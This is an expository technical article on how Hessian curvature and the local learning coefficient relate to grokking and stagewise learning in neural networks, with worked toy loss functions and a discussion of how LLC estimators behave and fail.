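# Loss Curvature as a Marker of Learning Phases and Grokking

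## Grokking, learning phases and what the Hessian measures

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps to lower the training loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs match the right answers on a fixed set of examples. The loss usually falls fairly smoothly, but abilities can develop less smoothly. A network may fit its training examples early and begin to answer new examples correctly only thousands of steps later, a delay that researchers call grokking. A language model may also learn one skill after another in recognizable stages.

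Loss curvature describes how steeply the loss climbs when the weights move a little from their current values. The idea that flat regions go with good performance on new data goes back at least to Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed a search for flat minima in 1997. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first described delayed generalization in *Grokking*, and they ended the paper with a plan to test whether measures of flatness track generalization on their tasks.

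### Curvature around a set of weights

Write w for the list of all weights and L(w) for the training loss. If the weights move by a small displacement d, calculus gives

L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd

Here g is the gradient, the list of first derivatives of the loss. H is the Hessian, a square table whose entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of the loss with respect to weights i and j. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the last term alone determines how much a small change in the weights changes the loss.

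The Hessian is symmetric, so it has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors, each of which the matrix simply multiplies by a number, its eigenvalue. At a point where the gradient is zero, moving a small distance s along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes the loss by about ½λs². If λ is large and positive, the loss rises steeply in both directions, and if λ is near zero, the loss is nearly flat. If λ is negative, the loss falls in both directions, so the point is not a minimum.

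A network with two weights can illustrate all of this. It multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and is trained on one example with input 1 and correct answer 1, so its loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The loss is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1, for instance at (1, 1) and (4, ¼), and these points form a curve. At any point on the curve, the Hessian has an eigenvalue of zero for the direction along the curve and an eigenvalue of w₁² + w₂² for the direction across it. At (1, 1) the second eigenvalue is 2, and a step of length 0.1 across the curve raises the loss by about 0.01. At (4, ¼) it is just over 16, and the same step raises the loss by roughly eight times as much. The gradient is also zero at the origin, but the eigenvalues there are +1 and −1, so the origin is a saddle.

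The network computes the same function at (1, 1) and at (4, ¼), but the curvature is eight times higher at (4, ¼) because, in this example, the curvature at a perfect fit equals the sum of the squared weights. Weight decay, a rule that shrinks all weights slightly at every training step, would move the network from (4, ¼) towards (1, 1) and flatten the loss without changing any predictions. Most grokking experiments use weight decay, so a fall in curvature may reflect shrinking weights rather than generalization.

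### What the spectrum of a trained network looks like

A real network has as many eigenvalues as weights, and the full set is the Hessian spectrum. Papyan (2018), in *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, estimated it for an image classifier with 28 million weights and 50,000 training images. A large mass of eigenvalues sat at zero, as one would expect with so many more weights than examples. A continuous bulk surrounded it, and a handful of outliers, arguably one for each class of image, lay far above the bulk. Some eigenvalues were negative. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) reports negative eigenvalues even after careful training, with hundreds of passes through the data and a starting learning rate (the size of each training step) picked from a hundred candidates. In *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural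 networks* (2019), the sum of the negative eigenvalues rose in proportion to the training loss. They therefore seem to result from imperfect fitting, and are weak evidence that training missed a direction that would lower the loss.

The Hessian is the sum of two parts, one built from the first derivatives of the network's outputs (called G) and a remainder built from the outputs' second derivatives, weighted by the current errors. Papyan traced the outlier eigenvalues to G and most of the bulk to the remainder. *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes* (2019) explains the shape of the spectrum with a simple model, the sum of a matrix with a few large eigenvalues and a full random matrix. The large eigenvalues stay separate from the bulk until the random part grows big enough to absorb them.

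*Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023) notes that the outliers are missing, or fewer and smaller, at the start of training and in networks deliberately trained to predict at random. This ties the outliers to learning of some kind. But a network that merely memorizes its training labels also learns to separate the classes on the training set, so the observation does not distinguish memorization from generalization.

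A Hessian can have millions of eigenvalues, so most studies track a summary of them. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue. The trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues, so a single eigenvalue of 100 counts as much as a thousand eigenvalues of 0.1, and negative values cancel positive ones. The rank is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, but in practice it depends on a cut-off because no clear gap separates the many eigenvalues near zero from the rest. The density is a histogram of all the eigenvalues. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that sharpness and trace ignore directions with zero curvature, and that rank counts these directions without distinguishing those along which the loss is constant from those along which it rises as a fourth power. The paper instead favors the local learning coefficient (LLC), which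 measures how quickly the volume of nearby low-loss weights shrinks as the loss threshold is lowered.

For a network with 28 million weights, the full Hessian H would have nearly 8 × 10¹⁴ entries and take up about three petabytes at four bytes each, so software never writes it out. Instead, it computes the product of H with a chosen vector v by differentiating the gradient along v, which takes a small multiple of the compute needed for an ordinary gradient. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a vector by H and rescales it until it settles on the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue in absolute value. The Lanczos method keeps all the successive vectors, makes them perpendicular to one another, and uses them to reduce H to a small matrix whose eigenvalues approximate the extremes of the spectrum first. Averaged over random starting vectors, it also estimates the eigenvalue density. *An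 Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) describes a system that does this for models with tens of millions of weights. Hutchinson's method estimates the trace by filling v with random +1s and −1s, computing vᵀHv, and averaging over many draws. The average converges on the trace, but any single estimate is noisy, so a small kink in a trace curve means little without error bars.

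### Grokking on modular addition

Most of the evidence on curvature and grokking comes from modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. In addition modulo 113, for example, 100 + 50 gives 37. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) listed all 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, drew 30% of them at random as training data and held out the rest. Each number is a separate symbol, with nothing in the input to show that 5 comes after 4. They trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network used in language models, for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Accuracy soon reached 100% on the training pairs, but stayed low on the held-out pairs until around epoch 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100%.

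The gap can be much wider. When Power and colleagues trained a network on half the table for division modulo 97, training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but held-out accuracy barely improved before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up. On another of their tasks, composing permutations, removing one percentage point of training data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40–50% when the training set was around 25–30% of the table. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, even when trained on 95% of the table, the network memorized its training data but did not generalize at all to the rest within the step budget.

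Much of what a network learns during grokking doesn't show up in its accuracy curves. Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm their network learned, which places each number on circles, using five key frequencies, and adds numbers by adding angles. This let them test at any epoch how well the network did with only those frequencies, and how badly without them. Until about epoch 1,400 the network memorized. From then until about epoch 9,400 the circular mechanism grew while both accuracy curves barely moved. Held-out accuracy jumped only between then and epoch 14,000, as weight decay removed the memorized part. A change in curvature at epoch 5,000 would therefore look like an early warning of the jump in accuracy, but not of the mechanism's growth, which was already under way.

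Explanations of the delay differ. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, attribute it to weight norm, the overall size of the weights. They argue that a network can fit the training data at any large norm but does well on new data only in a middle range, which weight decay takes time to reach. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that a memorizing circuit forms quickly, while a generalizing circuit forms slowly but produces equally confident answers with smaller weights, so weight decay eventually favors it. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that the network first fits the data using its nearly fixed initial features and only later learns features that suit the task.

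Researchers disagree mostly about the role of the weight norm in grokking. Kumar and colleagues produced grokking on modular arithmetic without weight decay and while the weight norm was rising, which explanations based on shrinking weights do not predict. Nanda and colleagues, in their own setup, saw no grokking without some form of regularization (a pressure towards simpler weights). *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the norm's causal role as unclear. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) cites a survey by Bertolotti and Cazzola in which the support for each family of explanations varied with task, architecture and training settings.

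These explanations lead to different expectations about curvature. If shrinking weights drive generalization, a fall in curvature may be a by-product, as in the two-weight network. The feature-learning explanation is linked more directly to the Hessian. Let J be the matrix of first derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. The matrix JJᵀ is the neural tangent kernel, which determines how readily each pattern of outputs can change, and "nearly fixed features" means that this kernel stays nearly constant. For squared-error loss, the G part of the Hessian is JᵀJ, up to a constant factor, and JᵀJ has the same non-zero eigenvalues as JJᵀ. So once the training errors are small, the Hessian's outlier eigenvalues stay nearly constant if the kernel does, and change if the network learns features.

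In *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026) show that weight decay leaves a small error on the training data even after memorization. Under simplifying assumptions, they derive that this error strengthens the kernel along the directions the task requires, until the held-out answers become correct. By the identity above, some Hessian eigenvalues should then rise on the way to generalization. The theory covers a particular class of networks with squared-error loss, and most grokking experiments use a different loss, but it is still a good reason not to assume that the loss must become flatter before a network generalizes.

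### Learning in stages

The transition in grokking is visible in the held-out accuracy curve. Transitions in language models are rarely visible this way, because loss on new text falls along with training loss while the way the models predict changes.

The standard example is the induction head. If a text mentions "Marta Kowalski" and "Marta" appears again a page later, an induction head looks back to the earlier "Marta", finds the word that followed it, and raises the probability of "Kowalski". It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which attaches to each word a record of the word before it. Hoogland and colleagues tracked a two-layer transformer with about three million weights as it trained on ordinary text. In the first 900 steps it learned which word tends to follow which, and from then until step 6,500 it learned common phrases of three and four words. Previous-token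 heads formed between steps 6,500 and 8,500. Induction heads formed between steps 8,500 and 17,000, and with them the model became better at using earlier text to predict later text.

Hoogland and colleagues drew the boundaries between these stages at plateaus in the LLC curve, then checked them against separate measurements of behaviour and internal structure. The check is essential because a geometric quantity used to define the stages, whether the LLC or curvature, cannot also be evidence that the stages are real.

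### Coincidence, prediction and cause

"Curvature marks the transition" can mean that a change in curvature coincides with the transition, predicts it, or causes it. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

The weakest claim is that curvature changes at about the same time as grokking, and even this is easy to get wrong. Many quantities drift during a long plateau, so two curves that bend at about the same step in one run are weak evidence of a link. The time of the transition has to come from something other than curvature. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses four time points from the accuracy curves, the steps at which training and held-out accuracy first rise above zero and first reach 100%. The runs also need repeating with many random seeds. The moment of grokking varies from seed to seed, so if the link is real, curvature should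 change earlier in the runs that grok earlier.

Testing whether curvature marks grokking also requires controls, meaning runs that memorize and never generalize. If curvature changes the same way in these runs, it marks memorization or just training time. Power and colleagues found a polynomial on which their networks did not generalize. Varma and colleagues argue that below a critical amount of training data the memorizing circuit is the more efficient one, so grokking should not happen. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, networks with large initial weights and no regularization stayed at their memorizing solution. None of these is a clean control, since a different task, less data or no weight decay can each change the Hessian directly, so agreement among several would be stronger evidence than any one. Whether a run counts as never generalizing also depends on how long it is trained.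 Notsawo and colleagues fitted a curve that gives the expected generalization step for each amount of training data, and gave up on a run if it had not generalized within 1,000 steps after that point.

Varma and colleagues continued training a grokked network on a much smaller dataset and saw its held-out accuracy collapse, which they call ungrokking. A curvature statistic that separates the memorizing and generalizing solutions should also reverse during ungrokking.

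A prediction needs a rule fixed before the test runs, such as "when this statistic crosses this value, generalization follows within so many steps", and then a count of the lead time, misses and false alarms on fresh runs. False alarms can only come from runs that do not generalize, so the controls are needed here too. Smooth progress before the jump is not enough. The measures of Nanda and colleagues improve steadily ahead of it, but they say they cannot tell beforehand when it will come. Notsawo and colleagues do attempt a forecast, from oscillations of the training loss in the first 400 steps. They mapped the strength of the oscillations and the accuracy after 10,000 steps over the same range of learning rates and weight decays, and found similar patterns. The similarity is suggestive, but it does not give an error rate.

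A forecast based on curvature must also beat one based on the training settings alone. Pracher and colleagues trained grids of networks on modular addition and found, as their theory predicts, that the time to generalize scales inversely with the product of learning rate and weight decay. They note that linear models, which learn no features, follow the same scaling. One can therefore make a decent guess at the time to generalize from the learning rate, the weight decay and the share of data in the training set, without computing any eigenvalues.

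To test whether curvature causes generalization, an experiment has to change the curvature and nothing else, then check whether generalization changes. The best template is an experiment on weight norm. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Khanh, Viet and colleagues (2026) first recorded the norm at which networks grok when left alone. They then retrained from the same starting weights on the same data, rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen multiple of that value. The networks grokked at every norm in the main range tested, but the delay grew exponentially with the norm, roughly doubling when the norm was held 10% higher. Rescaling the weights only once during training left the grokking time within about 15% of the untouched run, because the optimizer soon brought the norm back. A single change to curvature might be undone in the same way and give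 a false negative. The design is worth copying, but the size of the effect may not carry over to other networks. The results come from one small group's work on small networks, and the effect's size changed on a network with layer normalization, which rescales internal signals.

Doing the same for curvature is hard, however. In the two-weight network, nobody can change the sharpness at a perfect fit without changing the norm, because the sharpness is the square of the norm. The two can vary more independently in larger networks, but the available methods change other things as well. Sharpness-aware minimization, which minimizes the worst loss within a small radius of the current weights, alters the whole path of training along with the curvature. So does a change of learning rate, which under plain gradient descent also limits how sharp the solution can get (the edge of stability). *Spectral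 Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) suggests a partial remedy, which is to match runs on weight norm and then test whether the other candidate, in that case a measure of the network's internal representations, still tracks generalization. A similar curvature experiment would match norm, learning rate, data and seed, and let only the curvature differ. If the matched runs then grokked at the same time, that would count against the causal claim, even if curvature and generalization had changed together in earlier runs.

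## Curvature and degeneracy compared on loss functions that can be solved by hand

Loss functions of one or two weights can be solved with school algebra, whereas nobody can write down a transformer's loss surface in a usable form. A few of these simple functions show when the Hessian and the local learning coefficient agree, when they differ, and how curvature can change a great deal while a network's outputs stay the same.

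### Volume as a measure of degeneracy

Let w* be a set of weights at a minimum of the loss, and draw a small ball around it. Some of the weights in the ball have a loss less than ε above the minimum. Call their volume V(ε). As the threshold ε goes to zero the volume goes to zero too, and the LLC measures how fast. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it from a formula that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe found for models in which many settings of the weights give the same function:

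V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m − 1)

The exponent λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and the multiplicity m is a positive whole number. When m is 1, the logarithm drops out, and dividing ε by 100 divides the volume by 100^λ. With a lower λ, the volume shrinks more slowly, so more low-loss weights remain close to w*.

For the loss w², the weights with loss below ε lie between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is λ = 1/2. For w⁴ they lie between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. If ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the interval for w² shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02, but the interval for w⁴ shrinks only from about 0.63 to 0.2. The second derivative of w⁴ is 12w², which is zero at the minimum, so curvature there does not distinguish w⁴ from a direction with no effect on the loss. The LLC does, because such a direction adds 0 to λ and w⁴ adds 1/4.

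Contributions to λ from separate directions add up. For w₁² + w₂⁴, the region where the loss is below ε is an oval with half-widths √ε and ε^(1/4), so its area is proportional to ε^(3/4) and λ = 3/4. The Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues 2 and 0, so its rank is 1 and half its rank is 1/2.

The loss w₁²w₂², a product rather than a sum, is the loss of the two-weight network when the correct answer is 0 instead of 1, up to a factor of ½. It is zero along both axes, and the low-loss region is a cross whose arms narrow away from the centre. Inside the square from −1 to 1, the area of this region is 4√ε(1 + ½ log(1/ε)), so λ = 1/2 with multiplicity 2, although every second derivative at the origin is zero. The logarithm makes the exponent hard to read off a plot. Even at ε = 0.000001, the slope of log volume against log ε is about 0.44, and it reaches 0.5 only in the limit as ε goes to 0.

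Hoogland and colleagues add the example w₁²w₂⁴, which has a zero Hessian and an LLC of 1/4.

| Loss | Hessian eigenvalues at the origin | Half the Hessian rank | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | 2, 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| w₁²w₂² | 0, 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 0, 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The LLC column does not reflect the size of the curvature. For a loss of 100w², the interval has length 2√(ε/100), a tenth as long as for w², but it still shrinks as ε^(1/2). Curvature changes the constant c but not the exponent. Hoogland and colleagues warn against thinking of the LLC as the breadth of a basin, since a broad quadratic basin and a narrow one have the same LLC.

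### When half the Hessian rank equals the LLC

In every row of the table, half the Hessian rank is less than or equal to the LLC. This holds at any minimum, and the reason is short. Suppose the Hessian has r positive eigenvalues and the network has d weights. A smooth change of coordinates turns the loss near the minimum into

u₁² + … + u_r² + g(v)

where v stands for the other d − r coordinates and g is a function that is never negative and has no quadratic part. For the total to stay below ε, the sum of the squares must stay below ε by itself. The volume of weights that meet this condition is at most a constant times ε^(r/2), so the exponent is at least r/2. It is easy to get the direction of this bound wrong. The post *You’re Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* at first called the rank an upper bound on complexity and later corrected it to a lower bound.

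The bound is exact when g is zero throughout a neighbourhood of the minimum. The weights with minimal loss then form a smooth surface, and every zero eigenvalue belongs to a direction along that surface. In the two-weight network with correct answer 1, for example, the minima form a smooth curve and the LLC is 1/2 everywhere on it. Any quartic or higher term in g makes the LLC larger than half the rank.

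Some larger networks also fall in the exact case. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studies a network trained to add modulo p, with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. Each hidden unit has 2p incoming weights and p outgoing ones. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by four leaves the network's output unchanged, so each unit has one free direction. If the network is not too wide, and under assumptions that exclude special coincidences among the units, the LLC is (3p − 1)/2 per hidden unit, or 169 for p = 113.

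### Free energy and two competing solutions

The LLC comes from Bayesian statistics, where it determines which of several solutions a learner should favour. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability spread over all possible weights, and shifts probability towards the weights that best explain n training examples. The probability that ends up in a region of weights is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy. Lau and colleagues adapt Watanabe's formula to a region around a minimum w*:

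F = n·L(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded as n grows

Here L(w*) is the average loss on the n examples. In classical statistics, the coefficient of log n is half the number of weights. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that in models such as neural networks, the coefficient is instead λ, which is often smaller.

If two solutions fit the training data equally well but one has an LLC lower by 2, the formula favours that one by a factor of n², ignoring multiplicity and constants. The modular addition experiment of Nanda and colleagues used roughly 3,800 training pairs, so n² is about 14 million.

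Now suppose the solution with the lower LLC fits slightly worse, so that its average loss is higher by 0.01 and its LLC is lower by 10. Its first term is then larger than the other solution's by 0.01n, and its second term is smaller by 10 log n. At n = 1,000 these differences are 10 and about 69, so it is the more probable solution, but at n = 100,000 they are 1,000 and about 115, so it is the less probable one. The differences are equal near n = 9,100. Because both are large there, the probability moves from one solution to the other over a fairly narrow range of n. This sudden switch is the theory's version of a phase transition.

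Curvature affects the free energy much less than degeneracy does. When the loss is quadratic in all d directions, the free energy contains the term ½ log det H, where det H is the product of the Hessian's eigenvalues. Halving one eigenvalue lowers the free energy by about 0.35, regardless of the number of examples n. Removing a quadratic direction lowers it by ½ log n, which is about 4.6 at n = 10,000. If any eigenvalue is zero, det H is zero and its logarithm is undefined, which is why Lau and colleagues call this measure of flatness ill-defined for neural networks.

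Cullen and colleagues propose reading grokking as a move from a memorizing solution with a high LLC to a generalizing solution with a low one. The theory behind the formula describes what happens as the number of examples grows, while grokking happens on a fixed training set as the number of steps grows. They therefore use the LLC to determine which solution is statistically preferred, and treat when training reaches it as a separate question about the optimizer. The textbook switch goes in the opposite direction, from a lower LLC and higher loss to a higher LLC and lower loss. Grokking fits the case in which both solutions have nearly the same training loss.

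Lau and colleagues define the LLC on the expected loss over all data. A memorizing solution does badly on held-out data, so it need not be a minimum of that loss. It is, however, at or near a minimum of the training loss, so Cullen and colleagues analyse the loss on a fixed dataset.

A low LLC also does not necessarily mean that a function is simple. Lau and colleagues construct a model with a single weight w between 0 and 1, whose output is w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x). Here f₁ is a simple function such as the identity, and f₂ is a random lookup table. If the lookup table is the right answer, the best weight is 0, the squared error grows as w¹⁶ and the LLC is 1/16. If the identity is right, the best weight is 1, the error is quadratic and the LLC is 1/2. The lookup table therefore has the lower LLC. Lau and colleagues call the example contrived and conjecture that the LLC may track simplicity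 better in real networks. The theory does not guarantee that the generalizing solution in grokking has a lower LLC, so this has to be measured.

### Rescaling: the same function with fifty times the trace

The two-weight network, with weights a and b, has loss ½(ab − 1)². Its predictions are the same everywhere on the curve ab = 1, but the Hessian trace of the loss, a² + b², is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1).

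The LLC is 1/2 at both points. Near the curve, the weights with loss below ε form a strip of width about 2√(2ε)/√(a² + b²). The strip is roughly seven times narrower at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), but its width is proportional to √ε at both.

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved that the same thing can happen in much larger networks. They considered rectifier networks, whose hidden units pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative values with zero. Multiplying the weights into a hidden layer by a positive number α and dividing the weights out of it by α leaves every prediction unchanged. The curvature with respect to the incoming weights falls by a factor of α², and the curvature with respect to the outgoing weights rises by the same factor. A suitable α can therefore make the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian as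 large as one likes at any minimum where the Hessian is not zero. In deeper networks, rescaling several layers can raise many eigenvalues at once. So any such minimum that generalizes well can be made sharper than any given bad minimum without changing its predictions.

Measuring volume at one fixed loss threshold makes all minima in some networks look equally flat. Dinh and colleagues showed that in a rectifier network with one hidden layer, the connected region of low loss around any minimum with nonzero weights has infinite volume. In the two-weight network, the low-loss strip gets thinner as a grows, but too slowly for its total area to be finite. The LLC avoids this problem by using only the part of the strip inside a ball and measuring how fast its area shrinks as the threshold is lowered. Lau and colleagues prove that any smooth, invertible change of the weights leaves the LLC unchanged.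 Such a change multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, which cannot alter the exponent in the rate of shrinkage. These changes also preserve the rank of the Hessian at a minimum, but they can change its trace and largest eigenvalue.

It is less clear how much this matters for trained networks. Dinh and colleagues show that sharp minima with good predictions exist, but they do not claim that training reaches them. They also acknowledge the observation that minima found by standard training tend to be flatter when they generalize well. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports synthetic tasks on which trained models generalized perfectly whether they were sharp or flat.

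Some measures correct the Hessian for rescaling instead of replacing it. Relative flatness multiplies the curvature of the last layer by the squared norm of its weights. In the two-weight network, the curvature with respect to b is a² and the squared norm is b², so the product is 1 everywhere on the curve. Cullen and colleagues note that these corrections tend to work for only some rescalings, such as those of whole layers.

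Ignoring rescaling also has a drawback, because rescaling affects whether gradient descent is stable. With a learning rate of 0.1, plain gradient descent is stable only where the sharpness is below 20. It can stay at (1, 1), where the sharpness is 2, but not at (10, 0.1), where it is about 100. The trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian differ between these points, but the LLC does not. The Hessian is therefore more informative than the LLC about what the optimizer will do next.

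### Confidence: the same answers with almost no curvature

In the two-weight network, larger weights meant more curvature. With the loss functions that classifiers use, larger weights can mean much less.

A network that classifies inputs as yes or no can output a score z, the margin in favor of the correct answer, which gives that answer a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The logistic loss is −log p, and its second derivative with respect to z is p(1 − p). At a margin of 2, p is about 0.88 and the curvature is about 0.105. At a margin of 10, p is about 0.99995 and the curvature is about 0.000045, more than 2,000 times lower. The network gives the same answer in both cases, only with more confidence in the second.

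The growing weights do not make up for this. For a score z = ab, the trace of the Hessian is p(1 − p)(a² + b²). If a and b stay equal, the squared norm a² + b² grows from 4 to 20 between margin 2 and margin 10, but the trace falls from about 0.42 to about 0.0009, because p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially while the squared norm grows only in proportion to the margin.

This is a serious confound for studies of grokking. Once a network has memorized its training labels, it can keep lowering its training loss by becoming more confident about them, without improving on held-out data. Its Hessian then shrinks towards zero and the memorizing solution looks very flat. This alone could make the trace or sharpness fall during the long plateau. Weight decay counteracts the effect by limiting how large the margins grow, so the size of the effect depends on the training settings.

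Squared-error loss has no such effect, because the second derivative of ½(z − y)² with respect to the score z is always 1. Comparing curvature between solutions with the same training loss, or the same distribution of margins, would remove most of the confound.

### Estimating the LLC by sampling

The LLC is hard to compute exactly, even for simple models. There was no general formula for deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of weight matrices, until 2024. For other networks, researchers estimate the LLC with a method by Lau and colleagues that moves the weights randomly around w* and measures the average rise in loss.

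The wandering weights follow a probability density proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²)

The number β is an inverse temperature. A small β lets the weights climb to higher losses. The number γ sets the localization, the strength of a spring that pulls the weights back to w*. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ · (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*)

Leaving out the spring shows why this gives the LLC. If the volume of weights with excess loss below ε grows as ε^λ, then the average excess loss under this density is λ/(nβ), apart from corrections that vanish as nβ grows. Multiplying by nβ leaves λ. The result is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴, which matches the direct calculation.

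Following Watanabe, Lau and colleagues set β = 1/log n. *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss* (2025) explains that the average total loss at inverse temperature β equals the total loss at the best weights plus λ/β, with smaller corrections. At β = 1/log n, the λ/β term becomes λ log n, the same as in the free energy. An average of losses can therefore replace an integral over all weights, which nobody can compute for a large network.

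Lau and colleagues draw the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is close to ordinary training with added noise. The run starts at w*, and each step moves the weights down the gradient on a small batch of data, pulls them back towards w*, and adds random noise whose variance equals the step size. They discard the early part of the run and average the losses over the rest. On deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, the estimates agreed well with the known values, including when the run started from trained weights. For most other networks there is no exact value to check against.

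### What the estimate measures in a quadratic basin

In a purely quadratic basin one can compute the estimate in closed form. The result is a direct calculation, not a quotation from a published source. Let hᵢ be the Hessian's eigenvalues and uᵢ the displacement from w* along each eigenvector. The excess loss is ½ Σ hᵢuᵢ². The density then splits into a separate bell curve for each direction, with variance 1/(nβhᵢ + γ). The average excess loss is ½ Σ hᵢ/(nβhᵢ + γ), and multiplying by nβ gives

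λ̂ = ½ Σ nβhᵢ/(nβhᵢ + γ)

Each direction contributes between 0 and 1/2. The contribution is close to 1/2 if the direction's eigenvalue is much larger than γ/(nβ), and close to 0 if the eigenvalue is much smaller. The table shows three basins for nβ = 1,000, which corresponds to about 9,100 examples.

| Eigenvalues | Trace | Estimate with γ = 1 | Estimate with γ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 1, 0.001 | 11.001 | 1.249 | 0.955 |
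| 20, 1, 0.001 | 21.001 | 1.249 | 0.957 |
| 10, 1, 0.002 | 11.002 | 1.333 | 0.959 |

Doubling the largest eigenvalue nearly doubles the trace and leaves the estimate unchanged to three decimal places at γ = 1. Doubling the smallest eigenvalue leaves the trace almost unchanged and raises the estimate by 0.08. The trace is sensitive mainly to the large eigenvalues and the estimate to the small ones, so they can move in different directions during the same training run.

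The exact LLC is 1.5 in all three rows because each basin has three quadratic directions. With these settings, the direction with eigenvalue 0.001 contributes half as much to the estimate as it does to the exact LLC. The estimate reflects the loss surface at one scale, set jointly by β and γ, whereas the exact LLC is defined in the limit of ever smaller thresholds.

When the spring is strong, with γ much larger than every nβhᵢ, the formula reduces to (nβ/2γ) Σ hᵢ, a constant times the Hessian trace. Lau and colleagues similarly note that the average rise in loss under Gaussian noise of variance σ² is about ½σ² times the trace. In a quadratic basin, the estimate therefore changes from half the Hessian's rank with a weak spring to a rescaled trace with a strong one.

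That range affects how to read published LLC curves. Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10, but Hoogland and colleagues used 100 or more for their language models, with an nβ of about 22. If the basins were quadratic, an eigenvalue would have to be about 5 or more to count as even half used, and directions with much smaller eigenvalues would contribute roughly in proportion to their curvature. Real basins are not quadratic, so this does not show that those curves effectively measure the trace. The LLC and the trace also moved differently during training in their small regression transformer, which counts against that reading. Still, it would be worth checking each LLC curve against one computed with a smaller γ.

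The estimate for a memorizing network can fall as the network becomes more confident, just as the trace does. For example, suppose a single weight w is also the score, so that z = w. At margin 10, the curvature of the loss is about 0.000045. With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1, the weight contributes about 0.02 to the estimate, while a clearly quadratic direction would contribute 0.5.

### Where the estimator fails

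If the sampler's step size is too large, the weights overshoot along the sharpest direction and the losses diverge. In a quadratic basin, the limit on the step size is 4/(nβh + γ), where h is the largest eigenvalue. For the basin in the first row of the table, with γ = 1, the limit is about 0.0004. Lau and colleagues therefore suggest tuning the step size until the acceptance probability, a standard statistic for numerical error, averages between 0.9 and 0.95. They had to retune for each network size, and some of their runs on deep linear networks still diverged.

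A small step avoids this but can leave the sampler far from equilibrium. In the same basin with a step size of 0.0001, the direction with eigenvalue 0.001 takes about 10,000 steps to settle. After 1,000 steps it would contribute about 0.045 to the estimate instead of 0.25. The sharpest direction limits the step size and the flattest ones determine how long the chain must run, so a network with a wide spread of eigenvalues takes many steps to sample. Lau and colleagues discarded the first 90% of each run for this reason, and warn that even a slow upward drift in the losses can mean a serious underestimate. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that no theorem guarantees that the sampler converges. The method is also slow, and Hoogland and colleagues needed around 200 GPU hours to cover the checkpoints of their two-layer language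 model.

Sometimes the weights escape to a solution with lower loss. This can pull the average loss below the loss at w* and make the estimate negative, which a true LLC cannot be. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) describes chains that moved partway through from a solution with higher loss to one with lower loss. Smaller steps reduced the problem but required longer chains. A stronger spring also helps, but if it is too strong it outweighs the loss, and the samples no longer reflect the local geometry. There may be no spring strength that avoids both problems. In a grokked network, *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports a stable estimate of 147 ± 2 for one whole block, but the estimate for a single dead unit was negative and no calibration fixed it.

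The estimate therefore depends on its settings. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) chooses γ so that the sampler covers all of one minimum without reaching its neighbours, which requires knowing roughly where they are. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the localizing term ad hoc. The step size ranged from 0.00001 to 0.003 across five experiments in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025). Lau and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that under suitable conditions on γ the quantity they estimate equals the LLC once the spring replaces the ball.

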